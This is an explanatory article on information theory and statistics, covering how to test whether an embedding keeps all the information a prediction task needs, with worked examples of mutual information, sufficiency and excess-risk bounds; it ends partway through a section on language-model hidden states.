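# Testing whether a compressed representation keeps all the information a task needs

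## What it means for an embedding to lose nothing relevant

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from an input and that is then used in place of the input. The input can be a photograph with millions of pixels, a long document, or a night's readings from a heart monitor. The embedding is usually much smaller, often a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The program is now nearly always a neural network, a large adjustable formula that engineers fit to examples. Search engines compare embeddings to find similar documents. A hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans, too few to train a large network on the raw images, can fit a small classifier to their embeddings instead.

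The reduction deliberately discards most of the input. Whether that does harm depends on what the embedding is for. An embedding of chest X-rays can omit the patient's necklace without affecting a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it would then be useless to a manager checking whether radiographers ask patients to take off their jewellery.

Write X for the input, Y for whatever one wants to predict or decide, and Z for the embedding. The program calculates Z from X alone, without seeing Y. Labelled examples may have helped to train the program, but when a new X-ray arrives nobody has the diagnosis yet, so the program cannot copy it into Z. Whatever connection Z has with Y therefore runs through X. In the language of probability, Y and Z are independent given X:

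P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X)

This still holds if the program adds random noise to its output, as long as the noise has nothing to do with Y.

*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) explains that this situation arises when data are collected and predictions are made at different times or in different places. For example, a remote station sends a short code to a central office, or somebody stores a reduced data set that a colleague analyses years later. Often the person who designs the reduction does not know what Y will be.

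Statisticians have long argued about whether compressing data without looking at the outcome can discard what predicts it. Cook (2007) recalls in *Fisher Lecture* that the statistician R. A. Fisher, studying rainfall and wheat yields in 1924, wanted researchers to choose the weather variables without looking at the harvest records. A common way to compress data without using the outcome Y is to replace many measurements with their leading principal components, the few weighted sums along which the data vary most. David Cox objected in 1968 that Y could logically depend on the least important component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey granted in 1977 that a malicious person who knew the plan could always invent a Y that made it look terrible, but they did not believe nature works that way. Cook cites published regressions in which the problem Cox described did occur.

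Cox was right on the narrow point of what anyone can guarantee. If an embedding gives two different inputs the same code, it fails completely when the target Y is which of the two occurred. So "loses nothing" only has a meaning relative to a stated target, and making it precise requires a measure of how much the input X reveals about Y.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. Shannon looked for a number that would express how uncertain one is about an outcome and asked it to meet a few conditions. It should change smoothly with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. And if one splits a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the steps, weighted by how often each step occurs, should add up to the original.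 Only one formula meets these conditions, apart from the choice of unit:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

This is the entropy of Y, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.286 bits, because you can nearly always guess the result. If an outcome has two possibilities, one with probability p, its entropy is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

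Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. It is the entropy of Y at each value of X, averaged with more weight on the more common values. Shannon proved that H(Y|X) is never larger than H(Y), and that the two are equal only if X and Y are independent. A particular value of X can still increase uncertainty about Y. For example, a doctor who is almost sure that a patient is healthy may be less sure after one odd test result. But averaged over all patients and results, the test cannot increase the doctor's uncertainty.

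Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information also equals the average of log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))], which compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent. This form also works for continuous variables, with densities in place of probabilities, and it shows that X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and when Y is discrete it is at most H(Y). If Y is a yes-or-no diagnosis, for example, a scan can contain at most 1 bit of relevant information, however large the file is.

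The last quantity is conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

To find what X reveals about Y beyond Z, we group all cases by their value of Z, measure how much X still reveals about Y within each group, and average over the groups. This average cannot be negative, and as Györfi and colleagues note, it is zero if and only if X and Y are independent given Z.

### The information gap

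Adding and subtracting H(Y|Z) splits the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y into two parts:

I(X,Z;Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y|Z)] + [H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)] = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

This is the chain rule. One can equally well take X first, which gives I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X). The two right-hand sides describe the same quantity, so

I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X)

Now use the fact that the program calculates Z from X without seeing Y. Given X, the embedding has no further connection with Y, so the last term is zero. What remains is

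I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z)

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality, which means that no calculation on X can increase the information about Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, trace it to an appendix of Shannon's paper. The inequality applies to an ideal classifier that uses all the available information, whereas an ordinary classifier often does better on a good embedding than on raw pixels.

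The difference I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) is the information gap, and the identity gives two ways to assess it. We can estimate how much X and Z each reveal about Y and subtract, or hold Z fixed and look directly for anything X still adds about Y. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, proved a version of the identity in a very general setting, showing that conditional information equals the information in the full data minus the information in the reduced data. This extended a more limited result of Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler.

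The identity fails if Y leaks into Z. Suppose a hospital's software adds the patient's ward to each embedding, and doctors chose the ward after making the diagnosis. Then I(Z;Y|X) is no longer zero, and I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y|Z) − I(Z;Y|X). This difference can be zero or negative even when the embedding has lost much of what was in the scan. Anyone measuring a gap by subtraction should first make sure that Z comes from X alone.

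### An example with four inputs

For example, suppose X takes four equally likely values and Y is 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05 for the four values of X. Embedding A records only whether this probability is above one half. Embedding B merges the inputs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 and keeps the other two separate.

| Input | P(Y=1) | Entropy of Y for this input (bits) | Code under A | Code under B |
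|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.95 | 0.2864 | high | top |
| x₂ | 0.55 | 0.9928 | high | middle |
| x₃ | 0.45 | 0.9928 | low | middle |
| x₄ | 0.05 | 0.2864 | low | bottom |

The average of the four probabilities is 0.5, so before seeing anything one faces a fair coin and H(Y) = 1 bit. The average of the four entropies is (0.2864 + 0.9928 + 0.9928 + 0.2864)/4 = 0.6396. Hence

I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.6396 = 0.3604, or 0.360 bits.

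Under embedding A, the code "high" covers x₁ and x₂, and among those cases Y = 1 with probability (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75. The code "low" covers the other two, with probability 0.25. Both have an entropy of h(0.75) = 0.8113, so

I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.8113 = 0.1887, or 0.189 bits.

Under embedding B, half of all cases get the code "middle", where Y = 1 with probability exactly 0.5 and the uncertainty is a full bit. The outer codes keep their entropy of 0.2864 and each covers a quarter of the cases. The remaining uncertainty is ¼ × 0.2864 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0.2864 = 0.6432, and

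I(B;Y) = 1 − 0.6432 = 0.3568, or 0.357 bits.

So A keeps about 52 per cent of the information and loses 0.3604 − 0.1887 = 0.1717 bits, while B keeps about 99 per cent and loses 0.3604 − 0.3568 = 0.0036 bits.

The second route gives the same numbers. For B, X adds information only in the middle group. Learning which of the two middle inputs occurred lowers the entropy from 1 to 0.9928 bits, a gain of 0.0072 bits. The middle group occurs half the time, so the average gain over all cases is 0.0036 bits. For A, X adds information in both groups. In each group, learning the exact input lowers the entropy from 0.8113 to an average of 0.6396 bits, a gain of 0.1717 bits.

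The difference arises because A merges an input that makes an outcome nearly certain (0.95) with one that makes it only slightly more likely than not (0.55), while B merges two inputs that imply almost the same thing about Y. A is still good enough for someone who only has to name the more likely outcome, since it always gives the same answer as X.

### Sufficiency

An embedding with no gap is sufficient for Y. The term comes from Fisher (1922), *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, which described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", by which it meant replacing a mass of figures with a few quantities that ideally contain all of the relevant information. For Fisher, the relevant information concerns a parameter, a fixed but unknown number such as the bias of a coin or the centre of a distribution. A statistic is anything calculated from the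 sample, and it is sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter's value.

If a coin with unknown bias is tossed ten times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias. Seven heads, for example, can come in 120 orders, all equally likely whatever the bias. Once the number of heads is known, the order therefore carries no further information about the bias and can be discarded.

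Whether a reduction is sufficient depends on how the data arose. In an example from Fisher, lines pass at random angles through a point a fixed distance from a long straight wall, and the task is to find the spot on the wall nearest the point, using only the marks where the lines meet the wall. The average of 100 marks is no more accurate than a single mark, because a few lines hit the wall very far away. The median works reasonably well. For measurements with bell-curve errors of known size, however, the average is sufficient.

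Fisher also measured partial loss of information. One way to estimate the spread of a bell curve is to average the absolute deviations from the mean. Another is to average their squares and take the root. Both estimates approach the right answer as the sample grows, but the first needs about 14 per cent more observations to be as accurate. Fisher called the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger one efficiency. It shows how much information about a parameter an estimate keeps, and so plays roughly the same role as the information gap does for embeddings.

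An embedding's target is different from a parameter in one respect. The bias of the coin is one number, the same for all ten tosses. A diagnosis varies from patient to patient, so Y is itself random and has a joint distribution with X. The step from the one to the other is short. Cook writes Fisher's criterion as D | (θ, t) ~ D | t, which means that the data D have the same distribution given the statistic t whether or not one also knows the parameter θ. Put X for the data, Y for the parameter and Z for the statistic, and the criterion becomes

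X | (Y, Z) ~ X | Z

which is the statement that X and Y are independent given Z. Independence works in both directions, so one may also write Y | (X, Z) ~ Y | Z: anyone who has the embedding would make the same forecast of Y after seeing the original input. Györfi and colleagues define sufficiency for a random target in this way. In terms of information, the condition is I(X;Y|Z) = 0, or equivalently I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, use the same fact in a machine-learning setting: for a discrete Y, a function of X is sufficient exactly when it has as much mutual information with Y as any function of X can have.

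*φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* describes the random case in another way. It compares genuine pairs of input and outcome with false pairs, in which each outcome is matched with an unrelated input. The embedding is sufficient for Y exactly when replacing the input with its embedding makes it no harder to tell the genuine pairs from the false ones. One can train a classifier to tell them apart.

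Because Y is random, sufficiency depends on the population as well as the embedding. Suppose that Z is sufficient in one hospital. If pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on a scan, Z stays sufficient, because sufficiency is a condition on the distribution of X given Y and Z, which has not changed. If a new strain of the disease shows up in a detail that the embedding drops, Z stops being sufficient even though the embedding itself has not changed.

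The random version is easier to work with in one way. Fisher admitted that the original criterion was of little direct help, because checking a statistic would require its joint distribution with infinitely many other statistics. With an embedding Z, it is enough to check whether the input X adds anything to Z. Everything else one could calculate from the input is a function of X, so if X adds nothing, neither do those functions.

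### Minimal sufficiency

Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, since Z = X is always sufficient. An embedding is useful because it is also smaller than X, and the most compressed sufficient embedding is called minimal sufficient. Formally, Z is minimal sufficient if it is sufficient and one can compute it from every other sufficient representation. Equivalently, according to Cvitkovic and Koliander, any irreversible processing of a minimal sufficient Z destroys some information about Y. They think this definition may be too strict for machine learning because it considers every conceivable function, including ones that no practical network could compute.

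The word "irreversible" is needed because reversible processing does not change mutual information. Let Z′ be a one-to-one recoding of Z, so that each can be computed from the other. The data processing inequality then gives both I(Z′;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z′;Y), so the two are equal. Rescaling the numbers in an embedding, shuffling their order, or encrypting them with a fixed key therefore leaves mutual information unchanged, even though any ordinary classifier would fail on the encrypted embedding. For the same reason, a minimal sufficient embedding is unique only up to relabelling.

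For discrete inputs, Shalizi and Crutchfield construct the smallest sufficient representation by putting two inputs x and x′ in the same group if and only if P(Y|x) = P(Y|x′), and letting Z be the group. No sufficient representation can be smaller. If one gives two inputs the same code, both must lead to the same forecast of Y, because the forecast depends only on the code. The representation therefore merges only inputs that are already in the same group, so its code determines Z. *Computational Mechanics* applies this idea to sequences, where X is the whole past and Y the whole future, and groups two pasts when they give the same probabilities for all possible futures.

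Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that one must first require a representation to keep all the predictive information, and only then look for the smallest one that does. Reversing the order puts every input into a single group, which is as small as possible but useless for prediction.

In the four-input example, the probabilities 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05 are all different, so the recipe merges nothing and X is itself minimal sufficient. If each input came in two versions, say a colour and a black-and-white copy with the same probability of Y = 1, the recipe would merge the eight inputs into four pairs, which would still carry all 0.360 bits. Merging any of the four original inputs loses at least 0.0036 bits, the amount B loses.

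A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore break exact sufficiency. If the two middle probabilities were both 0.5, B would be minimal sufficient and would lose no relevant information. If they were 0.501 and 0.499, B would be insufficient, with a gap of about 1.5 millionths of a bit.

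## Which information a task needs depends on the loss

An embedding that loses 1.5 millionths of a bit is insufficient, yet hardly anyone would mind. Whether a gap matters depends on what wrong predictions cost. Anyone who tests an embedding must therefore first settle the target Y and the loss, a rule that puts a cost on each combination of an action and an outcome. The action can be a label, a forecast probability, or something physical such as shutting down a wind turbine. The average loss of a decision rule is its risk. Write L(Y|X) for the lowest risk that any rule can reach from the input, and L(Y|Z) for the lowest risk from the embedding. The difference

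L(Y|Z) − L(Y|X)

is the excess risk. It cannot be negative, because anyone who has X can calculate Z and follow the best rule for Z.

The usual loss in classification is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. In the four-input example, P(Y=1) is 0.95, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.05. The best guess from X is wrong in 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of cases, so the Bayes error is 25 per cent. Embedding A records only whether the probability is above one half. It keeps only about half of the information but leads to the same guesses, so its error rate is also 25 per cent. Embedding B keeps 99 per cent of the information but merges the two middle inputs, where any guess is then wrong half the time. Its error rate is ¼ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.05 = 0.275, or 27.5 per cent.

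Now suppose that Y = 1 means an email is spam, that deleting a genuine email has a loss of 1, and that letting spam through has a loss of 1/3. Deleting an email with spam probability p gives the lower expected loss when 1 − p < p/3, that is, when p > 3/4. With the full input, the filter deletes only x₁ emails, and its average loss is (0.05 + 0.55/3 + 0.45/3 + 0.05/3)/4 = 0.100. B keeps x₁ apart from the rest, so it allows the same decisions and gives the same loss. A puts x₁ and x₂ in one group with an average spam probability of exactly 3/4. The expected loss in that group is 0.25 per email whether the filter deletes them or not, and the average loss over all emails rises to 0.167. So A matches the full input when the loss counts errors and B matches it for spam filtering, but each does worse than the full input on the other task.

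### Every loss at once

Györfi and colleagues call an embedding universally lossless if its excess risk is zero for every loss. They proved that an embedding Z is universally lossless exactly when it is sufficient, meaning that X and Y are independent given Z. A tester who does not know which loss will apply can therefore check this one condition.

One half of the proof assumes that the code Z is sufficient. Someone who knows only Z then has the same probabilities for Y as someone who knows the whole input. Every action therefore has the same expected loss for both people, so they have the same best action.

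For the other half, suppose that Z is not sufficient. Then some event concerning Y has different probabilities for inputs with the same code, for example 0.95 and 0.55. The losses can be set so that acting on the event is better only when its probability is above a number in between, such as 3/4. The best action then differs between the two inputs, so a rule that uses only the code must choose wrongly for one of them. The spam filter is an example of this for A, and counting errors, which puts the threshold at one half, is an example for B. The version for two outcomes was already in a textbook by Luc Devroye, Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. Györfi and colleagues suspect that the general version was known too, but they could not find it in print.

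### One loss

The loss is often known, and the task may then need less information than sufficiency requires. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) calls an embedding Bayes-sufficient for a loss if some rule that uses only the embedding does as well as the best rule that uses the input. Inputs with the same embedding must then have at least one best action in common, but they need not share all their best actions. If every input has a unique best action, the smallest Bayes-sufficient embedding records only that action.

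The table follows Sevetlidis, with an added row for the spam filter. The last column gives the coarsest grouping of the four inputs that keeps all the information the task needs.

| Loss | What the embedding must keep | Grouping in the four-input example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | The most probable class | {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄} |
| Unequal costs, as in the spam filter | Whether P(Y=1) is above a threshold | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃, x₄} |
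| Squared error | The mean of Y given the input | All four separate |
| Brier loss (squared error of a probability forecast, two outcomes) | P(Y=1) given the input | All four separate |
| Log-loss | The probability of every class | All four separate |
| Any strictly proper score (one that only the true distribution optimises) | The whole distribution of Y given the input | All four separate |

When Y has only two outcomes, the last four rows are equivalent, because a single probability fixes the whole distribution. An embedding that is good enough for the Brier loss is then fully sufficient. When Y is continuous, the rows differ. For example, two patients can have the same expected length of stay in hospital even though one is much more likely to stay for months, and an embedding can merge them without increasing the squared error.

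Sevetlidis checked the theory on an artificial population with ten kinds of input, each with a sign, plus or minus, and one of five levels. For plus, P(Y=1) is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 depending on the level, and for minus it is one minus the corresponding value. An embedding that keeps only the sign reaches the same error rate as one that keeps sign and level, but its best possible log-loss is higher, at 0.5623 nats against 0.5038. A third embedding keeps sign and level and adds an irrelevant variable with seven values. In theory it performs as well as the second. With 10,000 training examples, however, its log-loss was 0.5073, against 0.5043 for the second, because the classifier had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10 and so needed more data.

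Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy measurements of the same ten kinds. Some networks learned to predict the more likely class and others the probability, and each had either a narrow or a wide output layer. After freezing each network, Sevetlidis trained a small second model, called a probe, to recover the sign and level from the embedding. Nearly every trained network kept the sign perfectly. From narrow networks trained on classes, the probe recovered the level in 20 per cent of cases, which is chance for five levels. It identified the exact kind of input in 21 per cent of cases for these networks, compared with 48 per cent for narrow networks trained on probabilities. For wide networks trained on classes, the figure was 37 per cent, although their training never rewarded them for keeping the level. The loss sets the minimum information a network must keep, and how much more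 it keeps depends partly on the width of its output layer.

A test on real photographs gave a similar pattern. Sevetlidis grouped 277 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife pictures, into 40 classes by biological family. Networks trained to predict either the family or the species produced embeddings of 64 or 512 numbers, and linear probes were then trained to predict both labels from those embeddings.

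| Training target and size | Family recovered | Species recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Family, 64 numbers | 82.3% | 31.5% |
| Family, 512 numbers | 78.9% | 42.9% |
| Species, 64 numbers | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| Species, 512 numbers | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| No further training after general pre-training | 74.6% | 46.2% |

Training on family labels made species harder to recover than before training, most of all from the small embedding. The experiment tests the theory indirectly, because it changes the target from family to species but keeps the same type of loss. A linear probe can also miss information that a more powerful probe would recover.

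Changing only the loss is the subject of Sevetlidis's *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026). Suppose that an engineer compresses an embedding until it keeps only what zero-one loss requires, freezes it, and later wants probabilities from it. No model on top of the embedding can then reach the best possible log-loss if the probabilities vary within a class. For a Y with finitely many values, Sevetlidis gives the exact size of the excess:

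excess log-loss = I(X;Y|Z)

With log-loss, the information gap equals the extra loss per case, which is 0.172 bits for A and 0.0036 bits for B.

An ordinary calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with how often the event happens, would not reveal A's loss. The best forecasts from A are 75 and 25 per cent, and the event does happen at those rates, but they are still worse forecasts than 95 and 55.

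### Several losses, and the cost of mistakes

Many embeddings have to serve more than one loss but not every possible loss. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who forecasts demand for an item in each shop. The retailer sells the item for 1 dollar a unit and buys it at a wholesale price c, which changes from day to day. Stocking t units when demand is y produces a loss of c·t − min(t, y). The best stock is the level that demand exceeds with probability c. If c is always 0.30, the embedding of a shop only has to preserve one number, the level that demand exceeds 30 per cent of the time. If c can be anything between 0 and 1, the embedding has to preserve every such level, and so the whole distribution of demand.

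Gopalan and colleagues look for the shortest list of averages of functions of Y that determines a nearly best action for every loss in a family. For the losses (y − t)², (y − t)⁴, …, (y − t)ᵖ, the averages of y, y², …, yᵖ are enough. For Y between 0 and 1 and losses that change only gradually with Y, the list needs about 1/ε entries to keep the excess loss within ε. If the losses are also convex (bowl-shaped), about 1/ε^(2/3) entries are enough. For ε = 0.001, that is on the order of 100 numbers instead of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A tester who can specify the family of losses may therefore accept a smaller embedding than sufficiency requires.

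Even with a single loss, keeping only the best action can discard too much. *Task-Sufficient Contraction* (Armstrong, 2026) considers a receiver who sometimes takes the wrong action because a later stage compresses the message further or adds noise. How much a mistake increases the loss then matters too. A merges x₁ with x₂, which both call for the label 1 under zero-one loss. Choosing 0 instead raises the chance of error by 90 percentage points for x₁ but only 10 points for x₂. An engineer therefore cannot use A to identify which inputs most need protection from noise.

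Armstrong shows that in classification, the extra risks of choosing each possible label together determine every class probability. The extra risk of choosing label a is p_max − p_a, where p_max is the probability of the most likely label. Summing over all K labels gives K·p_max − 1, which determines p_max and then each p_a. So an embedding that has to preserve the extra risk of every label must keep the whole distribution, even though the loss only counts errors.

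This does not happen with every loss. In another of Armstrong's examples, a scheduler has one unit of work to place in two time slots, and the cost is the sum of the squared loads. The best choice is the empty slot whether the existing loads are 0 and 10 or 0 and 20, but choosing the other slot costs an extra 20 in the first case and an extra 40 in the second. The best action is therefore too coarse a summary. The difference between the two loads is enough, because adding the same amount to both loads changes the cost of every choice equally.

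Armstrong also points out that an embedding with several users must keep the information each of them needs, so adding a user can only add to the distinctions it must keep. If the stated loss leaves out a consequence that turns out to matter, an embedding that is perfect for that loss may have discarded information relevant to that consequence.

### Blackwell's ordering

A and B each win under one loss, so neither is better under every loss. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell established when one signal is better than another for every decision. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) summarises his result, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains it using garbling. Signal 1 is a garbling of signal 2 if it can be produced from signal 2 by a possibly random procedure that does not use the truth. Blackwell's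 theorem is that signal 2 is at least as good as signal 1 in every decision problem if and only if signal 1 is a garbling of signal 2.

One direction is easy to see, because a person with signal 2 can make a copy of signal 1 and follow the best rule for it, so they can never do worse than someone with signal 1. The other direction is much harder to prove. Rauh and colleagues note that, for signals with finitely many values, a linear program can check whether one is a garbling of the other. Linear programs are a standard and fast type of calculation.

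An embedding is always a garbling of its input. It is sufficient when the input is also a garbling of the embedding, meaning that one can draw a substitute input from the embedding alone and the substitute has the same relationship with Y as the real input. With the coin tosses, for example, one can draw a random sequence with the same number of heads.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of embeddings unranked when neither is sufficient. Garbling never adds information, so a signal that is better in every decision also has at least as many bits about Y. Having more bits does not always make a signal better in every decision. B has nearly twice as many bits about Y as A, but A is not a garbling of B, because predicting Y from B gives more errors.

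Rauh and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker earns less from the signal that carries more information about a hidden state. The state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The decision-maker earns 1 for choosing the first action in state 1 or the second action in state 2, and nothing otherwise. With a signal that carries 0.31 bits about the state, the decision-maker earns 1/2 on average. With another that carries 0.66 bits, the average is 3/8. The second signal is good for identifying state 0, in which neither action earns anything.

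Lucien Le Cam introduced an approximate form of the ordering in 1964. It uses the procedure that best imitates signal 2 from signal 1, and the distance remaining between the imitation and the original is called the deficiency. The deficiency is at most ε exactly when signal 1 does at most ε worse than signal 2 for every loss bounded between 0 and 1. Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, use this idea to compare the embeddings of language models trained for different tasks. A tester would ideally compute the deficiency itself, but Fosse and colleagues consider it intractable in practice and estimate a quantity related to mutual information instead.

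If the loss is known, one can measure it directly. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) takes this approach for systems that must choose between answering a request, asking for clarification and refusing. A nearly perfect reconstruction of the input can still lack the detail that choice depends on. The paper therefore treats mutual information and reconstruction error as diagnostics and scores an embedding by the decisions it leads to.

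### What a small gap guarantees

Mutual information does limit the damage. For every loss between 0 and 1,

excess risk ≤ √(gap/2)

with the gap in nats. Györfi and colleagues give a short proof of this bound, which they credit to Or Ordentlich. It starts from a deliberately clumsy way to use the embedding.

Let f be the best rule that uses the input. A person who has only the code z can pick a substitute input at random from the inputs with that code, in proportion to how often they occur, and apply f to it. This procedure uses only Z, so its risk is at least L(Y|Z). The excess risk is therefore at most the risk of f on substitute inputs minus its risk on real ones.

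Write P for the real distribution of X, Y and Z, and Q for the distribution with the substitute in place of X. Both risks are averages of the same quantity, the loss of f, once under Q and once under P. Since this quantity lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance:

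total variation distance ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2)

Here D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/Q) over real cases. Q matches P except that it makes the substitute input and Y independent given Z. The divergence therefore equals the information gap, I(X;Y|Z), which gives the bound. If losses range from 0 to c, the right-hand side is multiplied by c.

For the two embeddings in the example, the bound compares with the true value as follows. A point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

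| Embedding | Gap (bits) | Gap (nats) | Excess the bound allows | Actual excess, error rate | Actual excess, spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1717 | 0.1190 | 24 points | 0 | 6.7 points |
| B | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 0 |

The bound is close to the true value for B when the loss counts errors, and far from it for A. Some of the gap is unavoidable because the bound has to hold for every loss, and the table includes only two.

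To guarantee an excess of at most one point, the square root must not exceed 0.01, so the gap can be at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats, or about 0.0003 bits. Some targets need a limit this strict. Suppose X takes two equally likely values, with P(Y=1) equal to 0.51 for one and 0.49 for the other, and the embedding discards X. The gap is 0.0002 nats, and the error rate rises from 49 to 50 per cent, exactly the one point that the bound allows. No bound that uses only the gap could therefore be much tighter. Such weak signals are common in financial forecasting, where a one-point advantage can be valuable, and a tester who relies on the gap there must measure it to the fourth decimal place.

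The bound can be much tighter for particular losses. Györfi and colleagues consider an investor who splits money among assets with the help of side information. If the investor sees only an embedding of that information, the best long-run growth rate falls by at most the gap, without the square root. A gap of 0.0002 nats then lowers the growth rate by at most 0.0002 per period.

They also extend the square-root bound to some unbounded losses, including squared error when the average of Y given X is bounded and the noise has no extreme tails. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) replaces the gap with related measures that have an adjustable parameter, and gives numerical examples in which some parameter settings produce a tighter bound. With all of these bounds, a small gap guarantees a small excess risk, but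 a large gap need not harm the task, as A shows.

### Decisions in sequence

A robot or a game-playing program makes many decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Armstrong warns that an embedding adequate for one decision may be inadequate for the following one. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such problems. At each step the program observes a state, chooses an action and may receive a reward, and it tries to maximise its total reward, called the return. Engineers often train the embedding of the state first, by maximising some mutual information on recorded experience without knowing the rewards.

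Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked whether such training can discard information the program will need. They call an embedding sufficient if any two states with the same code have the same value for every action, meaning the same expected return if the program takes that action and then plays perfectly. A weaker condition would require only that the two states have the same best action, but earlier work had shown that a program may then fail to learn the best behaviour, even though the embedding could express it. Because the rewards are unknown during training, Rakelly and colleagues require the stronger condition for every possible reward.

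Rakelly and colleagues compared three quantities that engineers maximise. Forward information measures how well the present code and the action together predict the next code. State-only information measures how well the present code alone predicts a later one. Inverse information measures how well two successive codes reveal the action taken between them. They assumed that the recorded experience covers every state and that training finds a true maximum, which is the best case for all three. Under these assumptions, they proved that maximising forward information always gives a sufficient embedding, and they found counterexamples for the other two.

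Rakelly (2022) explains the counterexamples with a self-driving car in a blog article of the same title. A car approaching a traffic light can stop or go but cannot influence the colour. The car's movement already reveals which action it took, so knowing the colour does not help to infer the action. An embedding can therefore maximise inverse information while omitting the colour, which the car needs to decide whether to stop. Requiring the embedding to predict the immediate reward as well does not help, because that reward is the same for red and green and only the next one differs.

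The counterexample for state-only information involves a car that must turn left and then right, or right and then left, to reach a city. If the recorded driver turned at random, the same two places are equally likely to come next from either intermediate junction, so an embedding can merge the junctions and still maximise the objective. The merged embedding lacks the information needed to choose the correct turn. In both counterexamples, a program that planned with the merged states earned a return of 0.5, compared with a best possible return of 1.0.

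Rakelly and colleagues also tested whether this happens with real networks, using a simple video game in which a paddle moves left and right to catch falling fruit. They trained embeddings of the screen on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and trained a program to play from them. The paddle does not affect the fruit, and the embedding trained on inverse information recorded the fruit's position poorly. A decoder for that position had an average error of 0.37, compared with 0.1 for the embedding trained on forward information. The program using the inverse-information embedding also learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action fully determines the gripper's position, so its current position does not help predict its later one. A decoder using the embedding trained on state-only information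 could tell whether the gripper was open only about as well as by guessing.

The differences grew when the background contained random coloured circles. The fruit error was then 0.47 for inverse information and 0.14 for forward information. A program that learned directly from the screen performed poorly in both versions of the game. Rakelly and colleagues note that an objective without a guarantee can still produce a good embedding in a particular game.

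Forward information is guaranteed to be sufficient for every reward, but it requires a larger embedding, because the embedding has to keep everything about the state that is predictable over time. A car's embedding, for example, would include buildings beside the road that have nothing to do with driving. Rakelly left open whether some other objective could discard more and still be sufficient for every reward.

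## Information that is present and information that can be used

An encrypted embedding keeps all its mutual information with the target but is useless to an ordinary classifier, so sufficiency alone does not show that an embedding is usable. After choosing the target and the loss, a tester therefore also has to decide what model will read the embedding and how many labelled examples it will get.

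Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. Under RSA, a common encryption scheme, anyone who knows the public key could in principle recover the plain text from the encrypted message by brute force, but no practical classifier can.

### Language models keep their input text

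A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then calculates a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Some steps in this calculation can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for example, removes differences of scale. Many researchers therefore assumed that hidden states lose some of the information in the text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token in decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights.

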